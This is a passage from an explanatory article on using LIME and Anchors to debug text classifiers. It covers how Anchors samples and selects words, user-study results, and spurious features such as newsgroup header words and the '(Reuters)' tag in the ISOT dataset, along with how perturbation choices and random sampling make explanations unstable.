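An anchor is also sufficient for the prediction without being necessary. In the spam message that contains both "free" and "winner", either word alone has a precision of 1, so Anchors returns only one of them. If a developer retrained the filter to ignore that word, the filter would still flag the message. LIME is more useful here because it gives both words the same weight.

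### The paper and the released code

In the 2018 paper, Anchors alters a text by replacing words with others of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. The copies therefore have the same length as the original and read more or less like sentences. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports that, as of February 2023, the released code by default instead replaced each word outside the rule with the token "UNK", for "unknown", with probability 1/2. The official release lacked the similar-word option but offered replacement by BERT. Alibi, a separate open-source library that includes Anchors, offers "UNK", similar words and language models. "UNK" is the default there too, according to Seldon's *anchor text* reference page.

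The choice of replacement can change the anchor. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* applies Alibi to a logistic regression that has classified a review as negative. The review calls a film "visually flashy but narratively opaque" and an "emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". When Alibi replaces words with "UNK", the anchor is "flashy". When it replaces them with similar words, the anchor is "exercise" and "vapid" together. Both anchors have a precision of 0.99. They probably differ because "UNK" adds no evidence in either direction, whereas a similar word can be praise, such as "gorgeous", which replaces "opaque" in one of the copies. More of the original words then have to stay in place to keep the prediction negative.

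The default code also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage. Lopardo and Garreau (2022) point out in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* that the two goals are equivalent under this kind of sampling. If each word is kept with probability 1/2, an anchor of one word has a coverage of 1/2, an anchor of two words has 1/4 and an anchor of three has 1/8, whichever words they are.

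Coverage calculated this way is nearly useless to a developer who wants to know how many real texts a fault affects. "Posting" has a coverage of 0.5 whether it occurs in one in ten newsgroup posts or one in ten thousand. Alibi's *Anchors*, the library's guide to the method, also describes coverage as a fraction of the sampled copies. Lopardo and colleagues instead define it as the share of documents in a corpus that contain the anchor. This number is more useful for debugging and is easy to count when a corpus is available.

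### Which words enter the anchor

Lopardo and colleagues worked out which anchors the default sampling produces when the classifier uses TF-IDF values. To simplify the mathematics, they replaced the approximate search with an exhaustive one. This search finds the shortest sets of words with a precision of at least 0.95 and chooses the most precise of them, breaking ties at random. Its anchors were close to those from the real Anchors code on short restaurant reviews, but less close on longer Yelp reviews.

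For a linear classifier, let *b*ⱼ be the coefficient of word *j* times its inverse document frequency (IDF), which is larger for rarer words. Let *m*ⱼ be the number of times the word occurs in the text and *a*ⱼ the number of those occurrences that the anchor holds fixed. Every other occurrence survives with probability 1/2, so the classifier's score for a random copy has the average

μ = *b*₀ + Σ *b*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ)/2

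and the variance

σ² = Σ *b*ⱼ²(*m*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ)/4,

where *b*₀ is the intercept. If the text has many distinct words, the score roughly follows a normal distribution, and the precision is approximately Φ(μ/σ), the probability that a standard normal variable is below μ/σ.

According to the formula, holding one more occurrence of word *j* fixed raises the average score by *b*ⱼ/2 and lowers the variance by *b*ⱼ²/4. For a word that supports the prediction, both changes raise the precision, and a larger *b*ⱼ raises it more. The anchor therefore includes words in descending order of coefficient times IDF until the precision reaches 0.95, and leaves out words that count against the prediction. The proof requires a few conditions, including an intercept that is not too negative.

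LIME ranks words differently from Anchors because it removes all occurrences of a word together. Suppose "superb" occurs once and has a *b* of 3, while "good" occurs four times and has a *b* of 1. LIME puts "good" first, since its total contribution is 4, but Anchors starts with "superb".

Lopardo and colleagues tested this result with the official code on logistic regression models. They measured the overlap between each anchor and the words the theory predicts, as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set. Over all positive predictions, the average overlap was 0.69 on restaurant reviews but only 0.35 on Yelp reviews and 0.32 on IMDB film reviews. For predictions with a probability below 0.75, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 respectively. A confident prediction stays the same when many words are removed, so many short rules pass the threshold, and the code picks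 one more or less at random. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) add in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the official implementation is not designed to return the best anchor. A developer explaining a confident prediction should therefore run Anchors several times before drawing conclusions from the words in one rule.

For neural networks, the same researchers replaced the coefficients with the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when a word's TF-IDF value changes slightly. The overlap on all positive predictions ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 across three networks and three datasets. These networks took TF-IDF values as input, so the experiment provides little evidence about transformers.

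The most troubling result for debugging is that Anchors can omit a word the classifier needs if that word is repeated often enough. Take a classifier that predicts "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs *m* times, the chance that at least one occurrence survives is 1 − 1/2ᵐ. With four occurrences, the rule "good" has a precision of 0.9375, which is too low, so the anchor needs both words. With five, the precision is 0.969, and "very" drops out of the explanation even though the classifier still needs it. Lopardo and colleagues also observed this in the official code, with some variation between runs.

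A shortcut could disappear from the explanation in the same way. Suppose a classifier sorts complaints only by company name, and one letter mentions the name five times. Even the empty rule has a precision of 0.969. The classifier depends entirely on one word, yet Alibi's guide interprets an empty anchor as a sign that the prediction needs no particular features. Removing all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does by default, would avoid the problem.

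The released code can also produce anchors containing words that the classifier ignores, which the exhaustive version never does. Lopardo and colleagues gave "indie" a coefficient of zero in a logistic regression and ran Anchors 100 times on one text. Four of the ten most frequent anchors contained "indie", which they attribute to the approximate search.

### Where LIME and Anchors disagree

LIME and Anchors both highlight a few words in a text, but they can highlight different words for the same prediction. Lopardo and Garreau compared them on classifiers simple enough for the right answer to be known. One classifier predicts "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives "good" the largest weight and gives "not" and "bad" smaller, equal weights. Anchors returns only "good", because that word is enough for a positive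 prediction and is shorter than the alternative, which needs two words. It returns the same anchor for a classifier that looks only for "good", so a developer could not use this explanation to tell the two classifiers apart.

In another test, a logistic regression had a coefficient of 5 for "good", −1 for "love" and 0 for everything else. LIME showed the weights of both "good" and "love". Anchors again returned only "good", which is correct as a sufficient condition. But only the LIME explanation shows that the classifier wrongly counts "love" as a sign of a bad review.

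Lopardo and Garreau also measured the difference on logistic regression models trained on three sets of reviews. In these models, a word's contribution is its coefficient times its TF-IDF value, so the most important words are known. For an anchor of four words, for example, they compared both the anchor and LIME's top four words with the four most important words in the model.

| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
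|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the most important words, LIME | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overlap with the most important words, Anchors | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Seconds per explanation, LIME | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Seconds per explanation, Anchors | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

LIME scores higher on overlap partly because the test measures each word's contribution, which is what LIME estimates. Anchors instead looks for a short set of words that is enough to keep the prediction, so a low overlap doesn't mean that the anchors were wrong as rules. LIME is still the better choice for a developer who wants a list of the words a classifier relies on. Anchors was also more than 40 times slower on film reviews, and its times varied greatly from one review to the next.

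### The 2018 user study

Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors to help people predict what a classifier will do, and they tested whether anchors did so with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two tasks used tables of personal data, one to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and the other to predict whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. The remaining tasks used a system that answered questions about two images.

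The students first saw some of the classifier's predictions without explanations, then one or two explanations from LIME or Anchors. Before and after each round, they predicted the classifier's output on new cases, 10 at a time for the tables and 20 for each image. They were told to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. In the results below, perceived coverage is the percentage of cases they predicted, and precision is the percentage of those predictions that were correct.

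| Task | Explanations seen | Precision (%) | Perceived coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Income | 1 LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 |
| Income | 1 anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 |
| Income | 2 LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 |
| Income | 2 anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest | none | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 |
| Re-arrest | 1 LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
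| Re-arrest | 1 anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest | 2 LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 |
| Re-arrest | 2 anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 |
| First image | none | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 |
| First image | 1 LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 |
| First image | 1 anchor | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 |
| Second image | none | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 |
| Second image | 1 LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 |
| Second image | 1 anchor | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 |

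Students had clearly higher precision with Anchors in four of the six comparisons. LIME was slightly ahead in the other two (re-arrest after one explanation and income after two). LIME's precision was much less consistent. On the first image, and on re-arrest after two explanations, students who had seen LIME were less precise than students who had seen no explanation. Students were faster with Anchors in every comparison, and 21 of the 26 preferred it.

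But the students also made fewer predictions with anchors than with LIME, or even with no explanation. Multiplying precision by perceived coverage gives a rough figure for the share of all cases that they predicted correctly. For income after one explanation, this is about 61% with LIME and 43% with Anchors, and LIME's figure is higher in all six comparisons. However, LIME also led to more confident mistakes, in around 28% of cases in the same example, compared with none for Anchors. For debugging, the caution that anchors encourage is probably useful, because a developer who is confidently wrong about a classifier may repair the wrong thing.

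The study is only indirect evidence about text classifiers. The image questions are the closest to text classification, since their explanations consisted of words, but the questions were short and students chose from only five answers. The students also didn't have to find any faults. They predicted what a classifier would do, which is useful for debugging but is a different task from noticing that the classifier does it for a bad reason.

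### Overlong and conflicting anchors

When a prediction is close to the boundary between classes, almost any change can reverse it, so the anchor has to hold most of the input fixed. In one example from the income data, the classifier gave a probability of 0.57 that a man earned more than $50,000, and the anchor needed nine of his twelve recorded characteristics. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else and reveals little except that the case was borderline. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be preferable here, and they expect the same problem with very rare classes. A developer who gets an anchor containing half the words of a review should check the classifier's probability first. If it is close to 0.5, LIME's weights are likely to be more informative about which words favored each class.

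Two anchors can also conflict. Suppose "posting" is an anchor for Atheism in one post, "scripture" is an anchor for Christianity in another, and a third post contains both words. The classifier can predict only one class, so at least one rule fails on that post. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely, partly because anchors have high precision by construction. That argument is weaker than it seems, because each anchor's precision was measured on altered copies of its own text, and the third post may look nothing like them. When a conflict does occur, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user, investigating further and perhaps raising the precision threshold. A conflict is also useful to a developer, because running the classifier on the third post shows which rule does not hold in general.

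## How do these explanations expose spurious features?

The word "posting" in the earlier examples comes from a real fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion group messages often used to test text classifiers. The SVM classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. Its only input was the words of each post, but its boundary was curved, so it had no fixed word weights for a developer to look up.

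LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. They come from the message headers, which record details such as the sending computer and whether the message is a reply. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts are in the Atheism class. Removing the headers doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relies on the names of frequent posters, which don't help it classify texts from other sources.

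Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups and still missed the fault. They add that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise. People tend to skip a message's header, so they could easily overlook the words that most influenced the classifier.

### From an odd word to a count

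An explanation covers only one post, but the developer can test the suspicion it raises on the whole dataset by counting how many training texts contain the word and how those texts divide between the labels. Among 1,000 training posts, about 220 would contain "Posting", 218 of them in Atheism and two in Christianity. If the two classes were the same size, the word would occur in 44% of the Atheism posts and 0.4% of the Christianity posts. A rule that predicted Atheism whenever "Posting" was present, and Christianity otherwise, would be right about 72% of the time without using any other word.

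The number of texts that contain a word matters, as well as how many of them share a label. A word that occurs in three texts, all with the same label, predicts that label perfectly but can't account for much of a classifier's accuracy. Such coincidences are also common in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Ravuru and Srivastava guard against them by requiring a pattern to occur in a minimum number of texts. They also test its association with the label on one part of the data and keep the pattern only if the association holds in another.

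The counts can't show whether a feature is spurious. "Scripture" might be as unevenly split between the labels as "Posting" and still be a good sign that a post is about Christianity, so someone has to judge whether the word is relevant to the task. The counts also can't show whether the classifier uses a feature as a shortcut. In sentiment data, Ravuru and Srivastava found patterns that correlated with a label, but their counterfactual edits indicated that the classifier relied on none of them.

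Counting how often a word appears in each class complements a LIME explanation because the count comes from the training labels, while LIME only queries the classifier. If LIME gives "Posting" a large weight and 99% of the training posts containing the word are labeled Atheism, the weight is unlikely to be a sampling accident. The count also finds the few Christianity posts that contain "Posting", which can be used to test whether the classifier relies on the word.

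### Which explanations to read

One explanation was enough to expose the newsgroup fault because header words affect so many posts. Other faults appear in fewer texts, and a developer with thousands of texts can't read every explanation. A random sample may also repeat the same few words. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed submodular pick, which chooses a small set of explanations that together contain as many of the important words as possible.

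The procedure first runs LIME on every text in a collection. It puts the word weights in a table *W*, with one row per text and one column per word, and ignores their signs. The importance of word *j* is

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ |*W*ᵢⱼ|),

where the sum runs over all the texts. The coverage of a set *V* of explanations is

*c*(*V*) = Σⱼ *I*ⱼ, counting only the words with a non-zero weight in at least one explanation in *V*.

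The developer decides how many explanations to read, and the procedure looks for a set of that size with the highest coverage. Coverage here is the total importance of the words in the set, whereas an anchor's coverage is the share of texts it applies to.

Suppose LIME has explained four posts, and every word in an explanation has a weight of 1.

| | posting | host | re | scripture | church | Coverage of this post alone |
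|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| Post 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Post 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| Post 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |

A developer with time for two explanations gets Post 2 first, because it has the highest coverage. Post 2 already contains all the words in Posts 1 and 3, so the second choice is Post 4, even though its coverage is the lowest of the four. Together, the two explanations show the developer all five words.

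Checking every possible set of explanations would take too long for a large collection, so the procedure adds one explanation at a time, always the one that raises coverage most. An explanation never adds more coverage to a set than it would to a smaller set inside it. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

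Submodular pick has three drawbacks for debugging. It needs an explanation of every text before it can choose any, so 1,000 texts with 5,000 altered copies each require five million queries. It also favours common words. A word with a weight of 1 in 100 explanations has ten times the importance of a word with that weight in only one, so the developer may never see a shortcut that affects only a few texts. Finally, it counts a word as covered after one appearance, whatever the sign of its weight. If a classifier uses a word sensibly in one text and wrongly in another, the developer may see only the sensible use.

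### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues next tested whether explanations help people choose the classifier that works better on new texts. They trained a second SVM on the newsgroup posts after removing many of the misleading words by hand. To test both classifiers outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject, so guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup posts | New web pages |
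|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Held-out accuracy again favours the wrong classifier, although even the cleaned one gets almost a third of the web pages wrong.

The participants were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had a basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six documents with explanations of both classifiers' predictions side by side, each explanation up to six words long, and then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a greedy method that removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes, and the documents were chosen either at random or by submodular pick.

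Workers were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four versions. They did much better when submodular pick chose the documents than when the documents were chosen at random, and in both cases they did better with LIME than with the greedy method. Since the simpler greedy method also worked well, much of the benefit seems to come from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

This was an easy version of the debugging problem. The workers could compare the faulty classifier with a repaired one, while a developer usually has only the faulty one. They also needed no special knowledge to distrust header words, which look out of place in a decision about religion. Because every worker saw explanations, the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the documents and predictions alone. A follow-up on the same data tested repair. Workers marked words for removal,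 and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without them.

The same paper also simulates this choice, using the pairs of random forests trained on product reviews with ten artificial features. A program acted as the user. It received a limited number of explanations and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then estimated how many predictions on the validation set depended on the marked features and chose the classifier with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than the greedy method, and LIME with submodular pick did best, especially when the program received only a few explanations. Because the program could identify every artificial feature, the result shows that these features appeared in the explanations, but not that a person would have found them suspicious.

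The best-known example in the LIME paper uses images. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow in the background. Among 27 graduate students, the number who mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25 after they saw LIME's explanations, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

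### Looking for less obvious faults

Errors, especially confident ones, are a natural place to start looking for spurious features. If a classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.98, something in the text has strongly outweighed the evidence for the right class, and LIME may show what it was. An error at 0.52 is less informative because almost any word could have changed the prediction.

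*Evidence-based clinical engineering* (2023) applies this approach to a classifier that identifies adverse-event reports involving health information technology. The paper uses LIME to examine four apparent false positives. The word "handpiece" was the main cause of one, because the classifier had learned to associate it with technology-related events. In two others, the classifier was right and the experts' labels were wrong. It therefore makes sense to check the label of each apparent error before looking for a fault in the model, or a developer may "repair" a correct prediction.

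A shortcut causes few errors on held-out data, so a developer should explain confident correct predictions as well as errors. Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, did this with classifiers of Portuguese fake news. For each classifier, they aimed to select five confident predictions of each type: fake news correctly identified, real news correctly identified, and the two kinds of error. They also added 20 random predictions. Two of the classifiers were so accurate that the researchers could not find enough errors of one type, so errors alone would have provided little evidence.

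Grouping explanations by word can reveal faults that look harmless in any one text. A single explanation that includes "Tuesday" is easy to dismiss, but the word should be investigated if it has a positive weight for the same class in 200 explanations. The developer can rank words by total weight or by average weight in the texts where they occur, and it is worth doing both. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* points out, in comparing LIME with SHAP (the family of methods that includes Kernel SHAP), that a rare word can have a low total and a high average. The total favours shortcuts that affect many texts, while the average also brings up rare words that have a strong effect.

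Comparing the weights of the same word in different contexts also helps. The word "handpiece", for instance, could appear in a report about software that failed to recognise a handpiece and in another about a handpiece that snapped in two. If it pushes both predictions strongly towards information technology, the classifier is treating it as a fixed cue and ignoring the rest of the sentence. If it does so only in the first report, the classifier may be using the context correctly. The comparison is fairer between texts with similar scores. When many words in a text support the same class and the probability stays near 1 when any one of them is removed, each word gets a small weight, even if the classifier would rely on it heavily in another text.

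### Recent cases in transformer classifiers

Explanations have raised similar suspicions about classifiers built on transformers, but there is often little evidence that the suspicions were right. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (2024) describes a system that sorts reports of patient-safety incidents by type, using an SVM on text representations from RoBERTa. The system correctly assigned one report to the equipment class, but LIME highlighted "our", "handle" and "or". The paper also lists the most common influential words for each type of incident across the whole dataset, including "was", "not" and "till". It concludes that the classifier does not always rely on relevant words.

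The conclusion is plausible, but the word lists don't prove it. LIME can give weight to a word that the classifier doesn't use, and some of these words may be more relevant than they seem. "Handle" could be part of a device, and "not" matters in a report that a pump did not start. Deleting or replacing the words in a sample of reports would better test whether the classifier depends on them.

An odd explanation can also mean that the text lacks the information needed to tell two classes apart, in which case removing suspicious words from the training data won't help. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) describes a BERT classifier of students' group work that detected one category well, although SHAP did not produce reasonable explanations for it. Telling this category from a similar one depends on whether students are following the instructions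 for an activity or organising how to follow them. The paper notes that BERT has difficulty making this distinction from text alone, and suggests using the model only to separate these two categories from problem solving and leaving the finer distinction to teachers.

Vicentini and colleagues tested explanations of fake-news classifiers based on BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT. The classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on two collections of news. In one fake article, LIME and Integrated Gradients, a method that uses the network's internal gradients, both weighted "Telejornal" ("newscast") towards fake. The researchers suggest that the classifier may link the word with discredited sources. Both methods also gave weight to common function words but disagreed about some of them, such as "de" ("of"), which LIME weighted towards real and Integrated Gradients towards fake.

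When Vicentini and colleagues removed the words that each method ranked highest, the classifier's confidence changed little, so the test didn't confirm that those words were decisive. Either the explanations were wrong, or so many other words supported the same prediction that the classifier didn't need the highlighted ones. Another experiment gives some support to the second possibility. When the researchers trained classifiers on texts without function words and numbers, accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 95.5% on one collection and from 99.1% to 96.0% on the other.

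### A source name that explanations did not flag

The most thoroughly tested recent example of a spurious feature in fake-news detection is the tag "(Reuters)" in the ISOT dataset, though it wasn't found with LIME, SHAP or Anchors. ISOT is a widely used collection of English news with 21,417 real articles, all from the Reuters news agency, and 23,481 fake ones from unreliable websites. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the tag appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

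Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, applied LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients to two non-transformer neural networks trained on the same collection. They tested the explanations by erasing the highest-ranked words. For one network, removing an average of about five of LIME's top words reversed the prediction. They concluded that all three methods pick up meaningful signals in the language. The agency's name still appears in one of their example articles, but they did not treat it as a fault. Their erasure test shows that the highlighted words matter to the network, but not whether those words have anything to do with truth. To judge that, someone has to read them with the origin of the data in mind.

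Verma next removed the tag and retrained the classifier. He measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of fake articles that the classifier finds with the share of articles it labels fake that really are, and has a maximum of 1. For a logistic regression on TF-IDF values, removing the agency's name lowered F1 by only 0.0049. Removing duplicate articles as well brought it down from 0.9935 to 0.9814. He then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest coefficients, including "said", "video", "Washington" and the names of weekdays, and F1 was still 0.926. The classifier had learned to distinguish a news agency's house style from that of a group of websites, and no short list of words could capture the difference.

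The same was true of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which Verma trained on the articles after removing the tag and the duplicates. It scored 0.9993 on held-out articles. When he trained it on some topics and tested it on others, it labelled almost everything fake and scored 0.26. Part of the drop came from the lower share of fake articles in the new test set. After he corrected for that, the score was 0.69, against 0.94 for the best linear classifier. DistilBERT still scored 0.99 on later articles from the same sources, presumably because the sources hadn't changed their style, so that test did not reveal the problem.

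Verma also tested DistilBERT on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements. Given a random fake statement and a random real one, the classifier gave the fake one the higher score only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The statements in LIAR average 18 words, compared with 415 in the ISOT articles, so some of this failure may come from the change in length and format. The topic test has a similar problem, since changing the topic also changed some of the sources. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that the classifier had learned to recognise false claims.

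A fault like this is much harder to find with word-based explanations than the one in 20 Newsgroups. "Said" and "Tuesday" are ordinary words in a news article, so a developer looking for absurd words in a few explanations would probably see nothing wrong. Grouping the explanations by word and counting them would show that "said" pushes the classifier towards real news throughout the collection.

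## How much does an explanation depend on the way the text is altered?

LIME and Anchors explain a prediction using only the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, and few people would write most of those copies. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad" when words are deleted. A sentiment classifier might handle that example, but LIME deletes about half of the distinct words on average, and training on whole sentences doesn't teach a classifier how to treat what is left. The explanation may therefore describe how the classifier behaves on nonsense.

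### Confident predictions on broken text

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that classifiers can behave oddly on text with words removed. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, measuring importance again each time, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Given the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street", one natural language inference classifier predicted contradiction with a probability of 0.977. It still predicted contradiction, with a probability of 0.706, when the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", although the premise describes people dancing.

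In this dataset, SNLI, the shortened hypotheses averaged 1.5 words. People could not do the task with them, and their accuracy on pairs where the premise implied the hypothesis fell from 76% to 28%. Feng and colleagues attribute the classifier's confidence to its training, which does not teach it to give fragments low confidence. They tried training it to do so, but the average length of the shortened hypotheses rose only to 2.2 words.

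In the eli5 tutorial, one surrogate fits the altered copies much better than it predicts the effect of a small edit. For the post about kidney stones, the tutorial replaces the usual surrogate with a small decision tree, which agrees with the classifier on 98% of the altered copies. The tree puts the probability of medicine at about 0.65 when "kidney" and "pain" are both missing, but the classifier still gives 0.89 when only those two words are deleted. The tree's figure is an average over copies that were missing those two words and usually many others.

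*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) raises a more basic objection. People expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data, but on inputs unlike that data, the classifier's answers depend heavily on accidents such as the random seed used in training.

Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. The explanation method removes a word by replacing it with BERT's mask token, so a word's importance is its score minus the mask's score. Two such classifiers might both give "decent" a positive probability of 0.6, while the first gives the mask 0.3 and the second gives it 0.9. The importance of "decent" is then +0.3 for the first and −0.3 for the second, even if they agree on every real word.

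An explanation based on altered text can still be true. Hase and colleagues accept that if the prediction changes after an input is altered, the alteration caused the change. But it is a mistake to assume that the classifier treats a word the same way in an ordinary sentence as in altered text. This problem is probably smaller for bag-of-words classifiers, which don't use word order, than for transformers.

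### What to put in place of a word

The same paper compares five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. The researchers trained each model with ten random seeds on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the removed words with the mask token or stopped the network from attending to them. Deleting the words, as LIME does by default, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 4.7 points more than the best method did. Averaging the predictions over replacements from a language model regularly gave an accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

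Hase and colleagues use a classifier's accuracy on altered text to judge how unfamiliar that text is to it. This is reasonable for comparing methods that remove the same words and add nothing, but less convincing for methods that generate replacements, which can change the meaning. If a language model changes "the film was terrible" to "the film was great", the classifier should change its answer.

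They also trained classifiers on altered text, adding to each batch copies of the training texts with most of the words removed and the same labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with words removed rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of what replaced those words almost stopped mattering. However, a developer can do this only with a model they can train, and the retrained classifier may not have the same faults as the one they wanted to debug.

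The extra training also showed that erasure tests can make a few words look sufficient when they aren't, because an ordinary classifier can be confident on fragments. On SNLI, a random search could find a few words that gave an ordinary classifier 1.5 points more confidence, on average, than the full text did. With the retrained classifier, the best words the search found lowered confidence by 15.4 points. The loss for Anchors rose from 11.9 to 31.0 points.

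### Variation from random sampling

Two LIME runs on the same text with the same settings can return different words because each run uses different randomly altered copies of the text. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of two newsgroup posts that a classifier had to assign to electronics or cryptography. Every run selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" for one post, but the words selected for the other were mostly uninformative.

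Two of the three words in the first explanation probably identify a frequent poster, since Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider. Zhang and colleagues considered the explanation credible because its words were consistent and relevant. Repetition is good evidence that LIME didn't pick the words by a sampling accident, but it can't establish that they are good reasons for the prediction.

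Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, measured how repeatable explanations were on several classifiers. They explained each text once, reran the method two or ten times, and calculated the overlap between the first explanation and each later one. The overlap is 1 when the two explanations contain the same words.

| Classifier and texts | LIME | Anchors |
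|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, restaurant reviews | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Random forest, Yelp reviews | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree, tweets | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Random forest, tweets | 0.97 | 0.49 |

LIME was more repeatable than Anchors in five of the six cases. The exception was DistilBERT, for which Anchors returned the same words every time. Removing those words lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.003 on average, so repeatability is not a reliable sign of quality.

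Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, provide a baseline for how much LIME's explanations of transformers vary when only the randomly altered copies of the text change. They used eli5's version of LIME on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with film reviews averaging 230 tokens (looking at the top five words), descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29 (top three) and texts from a gender-bias dataset averaging 11 (top two). Between 76% and 93% of the top words stayed in the list, depending on the classifier and dataset. A developer who compares explanations before and after a repair should therefore expect some words to enter or leave the list because of the random copies alone.

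### Variation from settings

Burger and colleagues also varied the number of altered copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for symptom descriptions, 82% for the gender-bias texts and 72% for film reviews. These figures include ordinary sampling noise, because each run also drew new copies. For film reviews, even slight changes in the number of copies produced clearly different explanations when there were fewer than 4,000, but the effect shrank as the number grew.

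Long texts need more copies because each copy gives information about more words at once. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes a classifier of pathology reports up to 3,000 tokens long. With 5,000 copies, LIME's explanations of the same report changed from run to run. After repeated runs on hundreds of reports, the researchers settled on about 50,000 copies, which raised the time per explanation from a few seconds to a few minutes. Random error in a weight falls roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so using ten times as many reduces it by a factor of about 3.2.

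The guarantee that Mardaoui and Garreau proved also requires many more copies for longer texts. The number of copies grows with at least the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies it by more than 500. The pathology example suggests that the number needed in practice grows far more slowly.

More copies can't correct for a badly chosen neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues showed this with artificial tabular data in which different features mattered in different regions. For one data point, LIME at its default settings selected the features that divided the data into regions. When they drew the copies from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide, LIME found the three features that mattered for that point. The kernel width plays a similar role for text, as the earlier example of "came" showed.

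### Variation from small edits

An explanation can also change sharply when the text hardly changes. Feng and colleagues tracked the importance of each word in a question about a company that won a free advertisement. At one step, "advertisement" was the most important word, but after they removed the least important word, "advertisement" became the least important of those that remained. They measured importance by deleting one word at a time, so random sampling did not cause the change.

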